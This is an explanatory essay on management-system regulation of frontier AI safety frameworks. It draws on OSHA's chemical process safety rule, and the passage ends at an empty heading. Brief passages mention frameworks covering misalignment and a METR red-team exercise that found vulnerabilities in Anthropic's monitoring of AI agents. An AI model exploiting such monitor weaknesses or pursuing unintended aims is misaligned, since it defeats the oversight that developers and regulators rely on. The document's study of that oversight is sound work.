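# Management-system regulation of frontier AI safety frameworks and the limits of inspection capacity

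## What are management-system regulation and frontier AI safety frameworks?

Management-system regulation is safety law that requires a firm to run a system for finding and controlling its own risks. The firm works out what could go wrong in its operations, writes a plan to prevent it, follows the plan, and submits to checks on whether it has done so. The regulator leaves technical choices, such as the type of valve or the thickness of a tank wall, to the firm. Governments apply such rules to food processors, chemical plants, pipelines and offshore oil platforms. Some have begun to apply them to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

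A safety framework is a frontier developer's written policy for assessing severe risks from its models and deciding which safeguards they need. Several companies wrote one before any law required it, and California now requires large developers to have one.

### Four kinds of rule

*Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a report by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, set out to compare "prescriptive" safety rules with "performance-based" ones. It concluded that people used both labels too loosely for the comparison to mean much. It instead classified rules by whether they require an action (a means) or a result (an end), and by whether they target one contributor to the problem (micro) or the whole problem (macro).

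*Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of the same National Academies report, uses cars to illustrate the difference between micro and macro regulation. The American auto safety agency addresses crashes through hundreds of separate standards for lighting, braking, stability and occupant protection, each dealing with one factor almost in isolation. For fuel economy, the same agency instead sets a required average for a carmaker's whole fleet and lets the company decide whether to cut weight, shrink the engine or sell more small cars.

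Two questions with two answers each give four designs. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who sat on the committee, helped to explain them to a wider audience in The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*. He has since applied the scheme to AI with the computer scientist Colton Crum. Their *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025) supplies the first three AI examples in the table below. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) supplies the last, a sample principle showing how a regulator might word a very general requirement. It fits the macro-ends row because it specifies the outcome but not how to achieve it.

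| Design | What the rule demands | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-means | A particular action or device | Put up a hazard sign in a set colour scheme | Program a chatbot to answer a request for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line |
| Micro-ends | A particular result on one part of the problem | An electrical component must pass a test for shock resistance | AI-assisted brakes must pass the same test as any other brakes |
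| Macro-means | A system for managing the whole risk | Set up and carry out a safety management programme | Set up and carry out an AI risk management system |
| Macro-ends | The absence of the harm itself | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards | Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure |

The macro-means row describes management-system regulation. A fixed technical rule, which prescribes the same specific design, action or test for every firm, belongs in one of the micro rows. The EU's AI Act already contains such a rule in its standard for the statistical properties of some training data, while the crisis-line rule is only a suggestion.

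Unlike the other types, macro-ends rules do not require a firm to do anything specific. They work through the threat of penalties or lawsuits if something goes wrong. The committee doubted that this threat is enough where the harm could be catastrophic. A firm may assume that the accident will never happen, or may know that bankruptcy limits what it could have to pay.

Real regimes mix the designs. Coglianese and Crum see no conflict between a crisis-line rule and a duty to run a risk management system, since a firm can still use the system to look for problems that no rule covers yet.

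### Why people call these rules "performance-based"

Under management-system rules, a firm typically devises its own risk analysis method, maintenance arrangements and procedure for handling changes to the plant. Rules that set a result and leave the method open give firms similar freedom, and the National Academies committee suspected that this is why both types came to be called "performance-based". When the committee mapped common labels onto its four designs, it listed "performance-based" twice, under micro-ends and macro-means.

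The committee thought the label was wrong for management-system rules because they set no level of performance. A factory with a limit on its sulphur dioxide emissions either meets the limit or misses it, but a firm under a management-system rule has no number to meet and does not have to show that major accidents have become less likely. It could hardly show this anyway, because catastrophes are so rare that ten years without one are weak evidence that the system works. A firm can also carry out every required step and still have an explosion. The rules rest on a presumption that steady attention to hazards reduces the odds of disaster, "even if that reduction may not be provable empirically".

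Management-system rules still prescribe some of what firms do. In the committee's words, they "literally tell firms how to manage themselves". A firm may choose its own valves, but it must do the risk analysis even if its safety record is spotless.

Under a management-system rule, officials can check that a firm has a system and follows it much more easily than they can check whether the system makes anyone safer. The wording matters because people who hear that an industry is under "performance-based" regulation will naturally assume that someone measures the performance.

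### Plan, do, check, act

Most management systems follow the same loop, which Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), teaches to employers as "plan, do, check, act". Coglianese and Crum call it the Deming cycle, after the American statistician W. Edwards Deming. A cold-storage warehouse that uses ammonia, a poisonous gas, as its refrigerant can serve as an example.

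1. Plan. The firm carries out a hazard analysis, a structured search for what could go wrong, how, how badly, and which safeguards stand in the way. A forklift might strike a pipe, for instance, and the leak might reach the loading bay before anyone smells it. The firm then compares ways of controlling each hazard and writes down which it will use and who is responsible.
2. Do. The firm puts up the barriers, installs the gas detectors, trains the staff and keeps records.
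3. Check. Someone tests the detectors, reads the reports of near misses and finds out whether the night shift follows the procedure.
4. Act. Managers study what the checks turned up and change the plan. The name of this step misleads a little, and the heading in HSE's *The plan, do, check, act approach* is plainer: "review your health and safety performance".

The firm then starts again, because the warehouse and what people know about it have changed in the meantime. HSE's *Plan, Do, Check, Act* explains that the process is a loop because one-off interventions rarely manage health and safety. HSE also allows that a firm may not need a formal management system to do this. A small workshop can repeat these steps with very little paperwork.

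A firm can also produce the required documents without changing how it manages risk. For example, it might write a hazard analysis, file it, and carry on as before. This is usually called pro forma compliance.

A management-system rule makes some version of the plan-do-check-act cycle a legal duty. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) does this in its process safety standard for plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. ISO, the international standards body, publishes a voluntary management-system standard based on the same cycle, ISO/IEC 42001, for organisations that work with AI.

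### What a safety framework contains

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies then in existence and counts the elements found in each. The table below summarises that count and matches each element to the step of the cycle it fills.

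| Part of the framework | Step | Policies that contain it, out of twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Plan | 12 |
| Capability thresholds | Plan | 9 |
| Evaluations | Plan and check | 9 say when or how often to test; 7 aim to draw out a model's full abilities |
| Safeguards | Do | 12 cover deployment; 11 cover theft of the model |
| Conditions for stopping | Do | 9 for deployment; 8 for development |
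| Accountability | Check | 12 |
| Updating | Act | 12 |

These figures record what companies wrote. There is much less evidence about how far they have kept to it.

Risk domains determine what the company will look for. Most policies cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and models that can automate AI research or act on their own. Policies otherwise differ. For example, Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation and misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), while Cohere, which sells to businesses, concentrates on risks such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs.

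A capability threshold marks the level of dangerous ability within a domain at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. In the version of its framework that METR compared, OpenAI set the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at a model that gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats. One way for a model to reach the "Critical" threshold was to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting promises as "if-then commitments", meaning that if a model has a given capability, the company will tighten security, restrict access, or stop.

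Companies disagree about how exact a threshold should be. Magic, a small developer of coding models, runs its full set of dangerous-capability tests if a model scores above 50 per cent on a public programming benchmark. Microsoft chose verbal descriptions, arguing that they are more flexible while the science is young. Both kinds of threshold describe what a model can do without quantifying how likely a catastrophe is. Bengio and colleagues observe that safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power.

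Evaluations, the tests a company runs on a model, belong to more than one step. The manager of the cold store knew before opening day that ammonia is poisonous, but a frontier developer has to train a model, or much of it, before anyone can test what it can do. Capability evaluations therefore serve as part of the hazard analysis, but they happen when the hazard already exists inside the company. Amazon also promises safeguards evaluations before release, which are checks in the ordinary sense, testing whether the protections hold. Microsoft repeats its initial assessment at least every six months because later fine-tuning and new tools can give an old model new abilities.

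There are two main kinds of safeguards. Security measures protect the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a stolen copy. Deployment measures limit what users can get out of the model, such as by filtering requests or vetting customers. The conditions for stopping apply when neither is good enough.

The policies differ most in substance on accountability, though all twelve include something on it. xAI names "risk owners" inside the company. OpenAI lets any employee report a suspected breach and promises to investigate. Anthropic went further in the version of its policy that METR compared, promising an outside review about once a year. But that review was to look at "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer would check whether Anthropic had followed its procedures but not whether the procedures were any good.

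The last step in the cycle is updating the framework. OpenAI promises to review its framework at least once a year. Google DeepMind's review covers both whether its framework suits the risks and whether the company has followed it. The documents do change. For example, METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and METR's running index, *Published company policies*, has since listed version 3.1.

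### Audit, inspection and supervision

The company that writes a safety framework also carries it out and does most of the checking. Outsiders can check the company's work through an audit, an inspection or continuing supervision, and people often use these terms as if they meant the same thing.

An audit is a periodic check of whether the management system exists, is followed and works. The firm may use its own staff or hire someone else. The outside review in Anthropic's policy would be an audit, but only of whether the system is followed. Some of METR's work is relevant to whether the system works. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. However, METR is a private organisation and has no legal right to enter a company's offices.

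An inspection is a check that the regulator's own staff carry out under legal powers, so the firm cannot choose its examiner or decline the visit. How much inspectors can find out depends on the regulator's inspection capacity, meaning how many inspectors it has, what they know, what they may look at and how long they can stay.

Supervision is continuing oversight by officials with regular access to a firm, modeled on bank supervision. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* (Wills) defines it as strong powers to gather information combined with the discretion to act on it. Bank supervisors read internal documents, interview staff at every level, look at new products before they reach the market and can demand changes, all without first opening an investigation. An inspector usually checks whether a firm has broken a particular rule, while a supervisor may step in over a worrying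 pattern that no rule covers. Bennett, writing on LessWrong, cautions against picturing supervisors as officials with desks inside the company, like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors. On this account, supervision requires wide access to information, continuous attention and long familiarity with the particular company, but not physical presence.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that outside assessments of whether developers comply with their own safety frameworks were still limited, in part because there were no standardised external audits. The National Academies committee had warned more generally that management-system rules will disappoint where firms lack the capacity to do what the rules require, or where the regulator lacks the means to audit and inspect them. For frontier AI, this raises the questions of whether the management system required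 by law can control the risk, and whether anyone outside the firm can tell if it does.

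## How does a management-system standard work, step by step?

OSHA's process safety standard for chemical plants (29 CFR 1910.119) is a convenient example because it is fairly short and its main duties have been in place since 1992. The stated purpose of the final rule, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), was to protect employees by preventing chemical accidents or limiting their consequences. OSHA's booklet for employers and workers, *Process Safety Management* (2000), lists disasters that preceded the rule, including Bhopal, India, in 1984, which killed more than 2,000 people, and the Phillips Petroleum plant in Pasadena, Texas, in 1989, which killed 23. OSHA proposed a rule in July 1990. Four months later, Congress ordered the agency to adopt one and specified much of what it had to contain.

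### Which plants it covers

The rule applies to any process that holds a listed chemical at or above a threshold quantity. eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the rule's current online text, sets thresholds from 100 pounds for phosgene to 15,000 for methyl chloride. The threshold for ammonia is 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so the rule covers a large cold store that uses it as a refrigerant but not a small one. The rule also covers flammable gases and liquids at 10,000 pounds or more, with exceptions for fuel that a workplace burns itself and for some storage tanks. It exempts shops, oil and gas drilling, and normally unoccupied remote sites.

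Whether the rule applies depends only on how much of the chemical a firm keeps on site, so a firm can avoid the rule by storing less but not by arguing that a leak is unlikely. A non-binding appendix to the rule sensibly recommends that small businesses store less, because less chemical means less risk.

Plants do not have to register with OSHA or notify anyone that they are covered, according to the agency's current enforcement directive, which Alaska's workplace safety agency adopted in full (AKOSH, 2024). They keep their analyses on file and produce them on request rather than submitting them for approval.

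### The fourteen elements

Under the rule, a firm first compiles process safety information, a written account of its chemicals, technology and equipment, including safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature and pressure. Other elements govern the daily running of the plant, covering operating procedures, training, contractors, mechanical integrity (the testing and upkeep of vessels, pipes and valves), permits for welding and other "hot work", and emergency planning. New or significantly modified equipment needs a pre-startup safety review. The employee participation element gives workers a right to see the hazard analyses and be consulted on them. The trade secrets element prevents a firm from withholding information from the people who do the safety work, though the firm may ask them to sign confidentiality agreements.

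The other four elements carry most of the weight, and the table gives their fixed deadlines.

| Element | Deadline | What the firm must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Process hazard analysis | Before a new facility starts up, then an update at least every five years | Every analysis, every update and the documented resolution of recommendations, for the life of the process |
| Management of change | Before the change | Up-to-date process safety information and operating procedures; the rule sets no retention period for the change form itself |
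| Incident investigation | Start within 48 hours | The report, for five years |
| Compliance audit | At least every three years | The two most recent reports |

### Process hazard analysis

OSHA's booklet calls process hazard analysis "the key provision". The rule names six acceptable methods and allows an appropriate equivalent. In a what-if study, the team asks what would happen if a valve stuck or a worker opened the wrong one. A checklist compares the plant with a standard list of known problems, and a third method combines the two. A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, examines the process section by section for possible departures from the design, such as no flow or too much heat. Failure mode and effects analysis starts from each component and traces what its failure would do. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause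 it.

According to the appendix, a checklist works well for a stable process but may miss recent changes. The rule itself requires only that the analysis suit the complexity of the process.

Whatever the method, the analysis must cover the hazards, earlier incidents that could have been catastrophic, the controls, and the consequences if those controls fail. It must also cover the location of buildings and equipment, human factors, and the range of possible effects on workers' safety and health. The evaluation of these effects is "qualitative", so it doesn't require calculating the probability of an explosion.

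The team that does the work needs expertise in engineering and operations, at least one employee with experience of the particular process, and one member who knows the method. The appendix allows teams as small as two people.

The steps after the analysis are more demanding than the analysis itself. The firm must address the team's findings promptly, write a schedule for the resulting actions, complete them as soon as possible and tell the workers they affect. It must also resolve each recommendation in good time and document how it did so. The rule requires only that recommendations be "resolved", which is weaker than requiring that they be "adopted".

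At least every five years, a team with the same qualifications must update the analysis and confirm that it matches the current plant. The team does not have to start from scratch, but the deadline is firm. In the directive's example, an analysis finished on 1 January 2020 is due for its update by 1 January 2025. A plant that has shut down and removed its chemicals may miss the deadline if it updates the analysis before bringing the chemicals back.

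### Changes, incidents and audits

A chemical plant can change a lot in five years, so the firm also needs a written procedure, called management of change, for reviewing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities before it makes them. A "replacement in kind", such as a new pump of the same specification, needs no review. For everything else, the procedure must address the technical basis of the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last, and who has to authorise it. This includes temporary changes, which have caused a number of catastrophes, according to the appendix. It recommends a time limit for them because they tend to become permanent if nobody monitors them.

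The firm must investigate any event that caused a catastrophic release or "could reasonably have resulted" in one, which includes near misses as well as accidents. The investigation team must include someone who knows the process, and a contractor's employee if the contractor's work was involved. Its report gives the dates, what happened, the contributing factors and any recommendations. The firm must then resolve the recommendations, document what it did, and review the report with the workers whose jobs it concerns.

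The compliance audit requires the employer to certify at least every three years that it has evaluated whether its procedures are adequate and whether people follow them. At least one person conducting the audit must be "knowledgeable in the process", but the rule requires no other qualification. The appendix recommends, but does not require, someone impartial with training in audit techniques. The employer may therefore use one of its own engineers, even the one who designed the procedures. It must document its response to every finding and the correction of every deficiency.

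### A reactor runs hotter

Suppose that a plant makes resin in a stirred reactor. Its operating procedures keep the temperature between 80 and 90 °C, and its process safety information gives 100 °C as the safe upper limit. A chemist finds that the plant would get more resin from each batch at 105 °C. (The figures are invented, but the duties are those of the rule.)

If she had wanted to go from 84 to 88 °C, the operators could simply have changed the setting. But 105 °C is outside the reactor's written limits, so the change requires a management-of-change review even though she expects no danger. OSHA has advised, in guidance for its Voluntary Protection Programs, that the review is required whether or not the change turns out to affect safety.

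The chemist fills in a change form. She describes the purpose, attaches her laboratory results as the technical basis, and states whether the change is a three-month trial or permanent. Someone must then work out how the change would affect safety. The appendix suggests a checklist for a minor change and, for a complex one, a hazard evaluation approved by the operations, maintenance and safety departments. The rule does not require a full hazard analysis for every change. This plant decides on a HAZOP. One entry might read as follows.

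| Heading | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Temperature rises above the new limit |
| Causes | Cooling pump fails; temperature sensor reads low |
| Consequences | The reaction speeds up and produces heat faster than the vessel can lose it; the vessel bursts and kills workers nearby |
| Existing safeguard | A high-temperature alarm, which depends on the same sensor |
| Score | Consequence 4, likelihood 4, risk class A |
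| Recommendations | Fit a second, independent sensor that stops the feed automatically; check that the relief valve is large enough |

The scores use a sample matrix that OSHA (2005) attached to a letter answering an industrial consultant's questions. The matrix rates consequences from 1 (no injuries) to 4 (includes one or more deaths), and how often a control might fail from 1 (not expected in the lifetime of the process) to 4 (expected yearly). Failure of an instrument component is one of the examples for likelihood class 4. A 4 on both scales gives risk class A, "intolerable", and the plant would have two weeks to reduce the risk to class C or shut down the process. With the second sensor, two independent systems would have to fail at once. The sample puts that in likelihood class 1, which lowers the risk to class C, "tolerable with controls".

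The plant manager approves the change on the condition that the new sensor is installed first. Engineers revise the limits in the process safety information and rewrite the operating procedures, and the plant trains the operators and maintenance staff. Because the safety information has changed, the plant also carries out a pre-startup review before it runs the first hot batch. The review confirms that the equipment matches its design and that the training is complete.

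Seven months later, dirt builds up on the original sensor. The reactor overheats and the new sensor stops the feed. Nobody is hurt, but an uncontrolled reaction could have burst the vessel, so an investigation must begin within 48 hours. Investigators find that the plant doesn't clean its sensors often enough at the higher temperature. The plant starts cleaning them more often and records the change.

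At the next audit, the auditor reviews this change as part of a sample. The auditor checks whether the manager signed before the first batch at 105 °C and whether the training records cover the night shift. The auditor may also ask an operator in the control room what the temperature limit is, because the appendix recommends interviews and a look at the plant as well as a document review. At the five-year update, the hazard analysis team reconsiders the whole process, taking into account the higher reactor temperature and the past near miss.

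### How much risk is acceptable?

The rule did not require the plant to use that matrix. OSHA offered it as a typical example and warned that it might not suit a particular case. Another firm could draw up a matrix in which a possible death always requires further work, or one that tolerates more risk. The rule sets no maximum probability of a fatal accident.

Small differences in judgement can greatly change how long a plant has to reduce a risk. If the team expects a control that prevents deaths to fail "several times" in the life of the process, the sample matrix gives class A and allows two weeks. If it expects "only a few times", the matrix gives class B and allows six months. Two competent engineers could easily disagree about which applies. OSHA's letter includes its own example of a reactor whose stirrer stops, letting unreacted toxic chemical escape into an enclosed work area, with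 injury or death the probable result. The only safeguard listed is a detector with an alarm. The sample rates this as class B, so the plant could keep running for up to six months while it reduced the risk.

The firm also decides which "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" to apply, and the directive confirms that OSHA does not select them. These may be published codes or, if they are good enough, the company's internal standards. If a plant does not do something that a published code says it "should" do, inspectors are not to presume a violation. But a firm whose chosen practices leave a hazard uncontrolled must adopt others.

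### What an inspector can cite

An inspector who believes that a firm has broken the rule can cite it, or formally charge it with a violation. In the reactor example, if the control system's records show batches at 105 °C and there is no change review, the inspector has grounds to cite the firm within an hour. The same is true if the five-year update is late, if nobody on the team had worked on the process, or if a recommendation from three years ago has no recorded answer. In each case, the inspector only has to compare the file with a number or a duty in the rule. An ignored analysis is especially awkward for the firm because its own team described the danger in writing.

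A poor analysis is much harder to detect. Suppose the plant held its HAZOP on time with the right people, but the team wrote that a cooling failure would be harmless because the alarm gives operators ten minutes to react. To show that this is wrong, the inspector needs data on how fast the mixture heats up and someone who can do the calculation. If the team overlooked a hazard, the inspector must think of it independently because the file doesn't mention it.

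The law does cover such cases. An analysis must "identify, evaluate, and control the hazards", and a bad one arguably does none of this. But when the consultant asked how OSHA judges whether the evaluation of effects on workers is complete, OSHA replied that it has no specific criteria and that its staff decide case by case during inspections. He worried that a firm could do what it thought right and then meet an inspector who disagreed. The inspector has no agreed standard to point to either. OSHA does say in the letter that an employer is in violation if its team identifies a hazard and its controls but does not adequately evaluate what would happen to workers if those controls failed, but inspectors must still judge what counts as adequate.

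Engineering codes give inspectors a more definite standard to check against. Once a plant has said which code its relief valve follows, it must document that the valve complies. If the valve is too small under the code the plant chose, inspectors can cite the violation fairly easily, although OSHA never specified a size. Inspectors have less help with the hazard analysis itself. The 2024 directive dropped the audit checklist that came with its 1994 predecessor, and it gives OSHA's interpretations as questions and answers.

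### Proposals to change the rule

The best-known critic of the rule's content is the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents but cannot issue fines. Its *Modernize U.S. Process Safety Management Regulations* (2018) argues that OSHA's rule and a sister rule from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) are nominally "performance-based" but work mostly as "prescriptive activity-based" schemes. The National Academies committee made a similar complaint about the label.

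The Board drew on its investigations of accidents at Tesoro's Anacortes refinery in 2010 and Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. It found that firms had no duty to reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", which roughly means adding precautions until the next one would cost far more than it is worth. They also had no duty to follow the hierarchy of controls, under which a firm tries to remove a hazard before adding devices to contain it. The Board found no mechanism to ensure continuous improvement either. It wanted hazard analyses to document these choices, show that safeguards are sufficient, and review how equipment deteriorates, for example through corrosion.

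The plant stopped reducing the reactor's risk once it reached class C, which was tolerable under the plant's own matrix. The Board's proposals would have required it to consider smaller batches or a less reactive recipe, and to check whether hotter resin corrodes the steel. An inspector could then have challenged its reasons for rejecting the safer design. That would still take an inspector who understands reactors, so the Board also called for a more proactive and technically qualified regulator.

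The rule also has a gap in its coverage of management of change. It covers changes to equipment and procedures, but CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* points out that it does not require a review of organisational, staffing or budget changes. The resin plant therefore has to fill in a form to raise the temperature by fifteen degrees, but not to halve the number of operators watching it. The Board asked OSHA to close this gap after the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. Of the 26 recommendations it made then, this is the only one still open, and in March 2025 the Board listed OSHA's response as "unacceptable".

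OSHA has considered revising the rule but has not done so. In 2022 it announced that it was looking at changes to the rule's scope and provisions, according to AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists. The project moved to the government's list of long-term actions in September 2025, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025). It is still on that list in the 2026 agenda, which means OSHA expects to take no new regulatory action on it within twelve months, according to a law firm's summary, Orr & Reno's *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026*. As of mid-August 2026, the rule's text had last been amended in April 2019.

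The EPA expanded its sister rule in 2024, but in February 2026 it proposed reversing much of that expansion, partly to bring the rule closer to OSHA's requirements. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), another law firm's summary, still described this as a proposal in August.

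## Why regulate frontier AI this way instead of by fixed technical rules?

Inspectors can enforce a fixed technical rule more easily than a duty to do a good hazard analysis. Anyone who wants to regulate AI developers through their management systems therefore needs a good reason to give up that advantage.

### When a management-system rule makes sense

Long before Coglianese wrote about AI, he and Lazer gave a general answer in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They divide what a firm does into three stages: planning, acting and producing results. A government can intervene at any stage by making the firm plan, telling it what equipment to use, or limiting the harm it causes.

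They argue that because information costs money, the best choice depends on how easily officials can measure the harm (or something that closely tracks it) and how similar the firms are. If information and enforcement were free, the choice would hardly matter, because officials could write an endlessly detailed equipment rule that suited every plant and changed with every invention.

| | Firms are alike and their technology is stable | Firms differ or their technology keeps changing |
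|---|---|---|
| Results are easy to measure | Prescribe the equipment or limit the harm | Limit the harm |
| Results are hard to measure | Prescribe the equipment | Require a management system |

A limit on harm lets each firm find the cheapest way to meet it, but only works if someone can measure the harm. A rule requiring specific equipment doesn't depend on that measurement, and if firms are alike, officials only have to find the right design once. When firms differ and harm is hard to measure, officials can neither name the right equipment nor judge a firm by its results. The firm knows its own plant, so the government makes it do the analysis.

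Food safety fits this description. American meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but fresh meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results come back. Requiring standard equipment would not have worked either, because food plants vary too much. The Food and Drug Administration said that no two juice makers used the same ingredients, techniques and premises. Federal agencies therefore required food companies to work out where contamination could occur and how to control it.

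A management-system rule is worth considering under these conditions, but the firm with the information may not want to use it. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a firm that sees a 10 per cent chance that planning will save it $1 million. Planning is worth $100,000 to this firm, so it will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. But if there is also a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal something that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million on it, the expected value of planning falls to minus $100,000 and the firm would prefer not to plan.

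Suppose the planning itself costs $50,000. The firm will then plan only if it expects to lose more than $150,000 by refusing. If the regulator catches one offender in ten, the fine must exceed $1.5 million.

Coglianese and Lazer think that most regulated firms have too little incentive of their own to plan properly or to carry out an expensive plan, so the regulator has to enforce both the planning and the implementation. Frontier developers are probably in the same position. A thorough search for dangerous capabilities costs money, and finding one may delay a launch. If the law only held developers to policies they had volunteered, they would also have a reason to promise less.

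### The argument for AI

Coglianese and Crum apply this reasoning to AI. The "guardrails" in their title are fixed rules, which stay where the regulator puts them. They compare management-system regulation to a leash, which gives a dog room to explore but requires someone to hold the other end. Their argument rests on three premises.

One reason is that AI systems, which include skin cancer detectors, film recommenders, chatbots and self-driving cars, go wrong in very different ways. In 2018, a self-driving test car in Arizona killed a woman crossing the road. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to identify her correctly. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that favoured men because it had learned from a pool of mostly male applicants. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have catalogued more than 1,000 risks from AI. A rule has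 to generalise about the things it covers, and Coglianese and Crum doubt that one set of designs or tests could cover all these systems and risks.

Frontier AI also changes quickly. Developers reconfigure their models and train them on new data, and users keep finding new uses for them. A product may therefore have changed by the time a regulator has settled on the right design for it.

The remaining premise is that regulators know less than developers. For example, a regulator who doesn't know enough about how a model learns might choose a sensible-sounding rule that bans the use of race as a variable. The model can still discriminate by using postcodes, which often correlate with race, and the ban may make this harder for the developer to discover and correct.

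Coglianese and Crum add that harmful outputs are often too numerous or too hard to define for an outsider to monitor. That puts AI in the bottom right corner of the table. They cite studies of food and pollution rules as evidence that management-system rules can reduce risk, but do not treat success as guaranteed.

They also warn that, without continuing oversight, firms may "go through the motions" of compliance. They conclude that someone must audit the firms, with access to information about how a model was trained and how it operates. This is a demanding condition. Even an honest firm can do a poor analysis under a management-system rule without realising it, whereas it can follow a fixed rule without an inspector's help.

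### Does it hold for a handful of developers?

Coglianese and Crum write about AI in general, while laws on safety frameworks cover only frontier companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of such companies in the United States at five to ten. By contrast, Coglianese and Lazer reported that OSHA's process safety rule covered more than 25,000 facilities. An agency can't get to know 25,000 facilities, but it could assign a team to each of ten developers and, if necessary, write separate rules for each.

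Variety between firms is therefore a weak reason to choose management-system rules for frontier AI. The companies also build broadly similar products. Schuett and colleagues note, though, that the best way to draw out a model's abilities can vary considerably between models. This complicates test protocols, but it hardly rules out fixed rules on other matters.

The variety of uses is a better argument for management-system regulation, because it makes safety hard to measure. A single general-purpose model can write a poem, debug a program or explain a laboratory technique, and a regulator cannot test every possible use. Catastrophes are also too rare to provide a useful record of results.

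A more important reason is that AI changes fast enough to make fixed technical rules outdated quickly. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As Ball and Ramakrishnan explain, no research had shown that models become dangerous at that threshold. Supporters mostly defended it as a rough way to capture the next generation of models. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. That same month, OpenAI released the first models in its o1 series, which got better results by reasoning at length before answering, without a huge increase in training. The small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Such models also do better on many tasks when they have longer to think, and the amount of computing used in training doesn't measure that improvement.

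The number was also harder to apply than it looked. It was unclear whether a developer should count repeated work twice when a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, or whether to include the computing used to generate artificial training data.

This example is a limited argument for management-system rules, because the threshold determined which models the bill covered, and the bill would then have required their developers to write safety plans. Even a management-system law needs some fixed lines. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company rather than the model, for instance on its annual spending on AI research and development. They would also have regulators look at a developer's activities as a whole, including how it protects secret algorithms and watches for sabotage by its own staff.

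The speed of AI development is a strong argument against putting technical details in a statute, because legislation usually takes longest to change, but it doesn't rule out every fixed technical rule. An agency might be able to update a rule every year, though Schuett and colleagues point out that this depends on the country. A developer's own plan goes out of date as quickly as a rule. The company can revise the plan within a week, but can also weaken it in that time.

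The regulator's lack of information is the most important premise and also the most awkward. Schuett and colleagues agree that most of the expertise is inside the companies, which know things about their models that outsiders don't. They contrast this with nuclear power, which the US military developed first, so regulators started out knowing more than the industry. Security is a partial exception for AI, because government specialists have more experience than many companies in defending against foreign states.

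Officials who know too little to write a rule may also know too little to judge a developer's plan. Schuett and colleagues answer that assessing a safety practice is much easier than specifying one, and that regulators can ask independent experts for help. This is plausible, since readers can often find a flaw in an argument they could not have written. But Schuett and colleagues list it as an assumption, and OSHA's reliance on its inspectors' case-by-case judgement gives some reason for doubt.

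Developers may also keep quiet about hazards they know of. Coglianese and Lazer observe that a firm gains little by writing down a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to find themselves, particularly if it would be expensive to fix. The firm's special knowledge is most valuable in these cases. Regulators' lack of knowledge is a good reason for them not to write detailed rules, but it also makes a management-system rule harder to enforce.

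### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues propose starting with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce the risks from frontier AI to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties would closely monitor how developers complied, and governments would urgently build up their own expertise. The rules would become more specific as good practices emerged.

Regulation by principle has much in common with management-system regulation, since a developer could comply by writing and following a good safety framework. The two differ when a company has completed every step and the model is still dangerous. The company has then complied with a pure management-system rule, but under a principle an official can still tell it that the remaining risk is too high. Someone then has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the company may not know the answer in advance. Schuett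 and colleagues think that frontier developers can cope with this uncertainty because they are few and rich.

They base their case on several assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood, that safety practices are immature and that developers are best placed to improve them. They accept that more fixed rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong. They also assume that developers' interests differ from the public's, but admit that this could support either side, because a company might interpret a principle to suit itself or exploit the loopholes in a rule.

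The best argument for fixed rules is that officials can enforce them against a company that does not want to cooperate. Regulators could specify which training procedures are allowed, ban certain capabilities or cap the computing power used in training. Schuett and colleagues would find fixed rules more attractive if adequate safeguards existed and policymakers could state them. In 2024 they thought these conditions held for some duties but not for frontier safety as a whole.

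Principles also do not inevitably turn into rules. American nuclear regulation moved the other way, from detailed rules towards principles, starting in the 1990s. The rules had not prevented the accident at Three Mile Island, yet they were a heavy burden on the industry.

### Approval before release and liability afterwards

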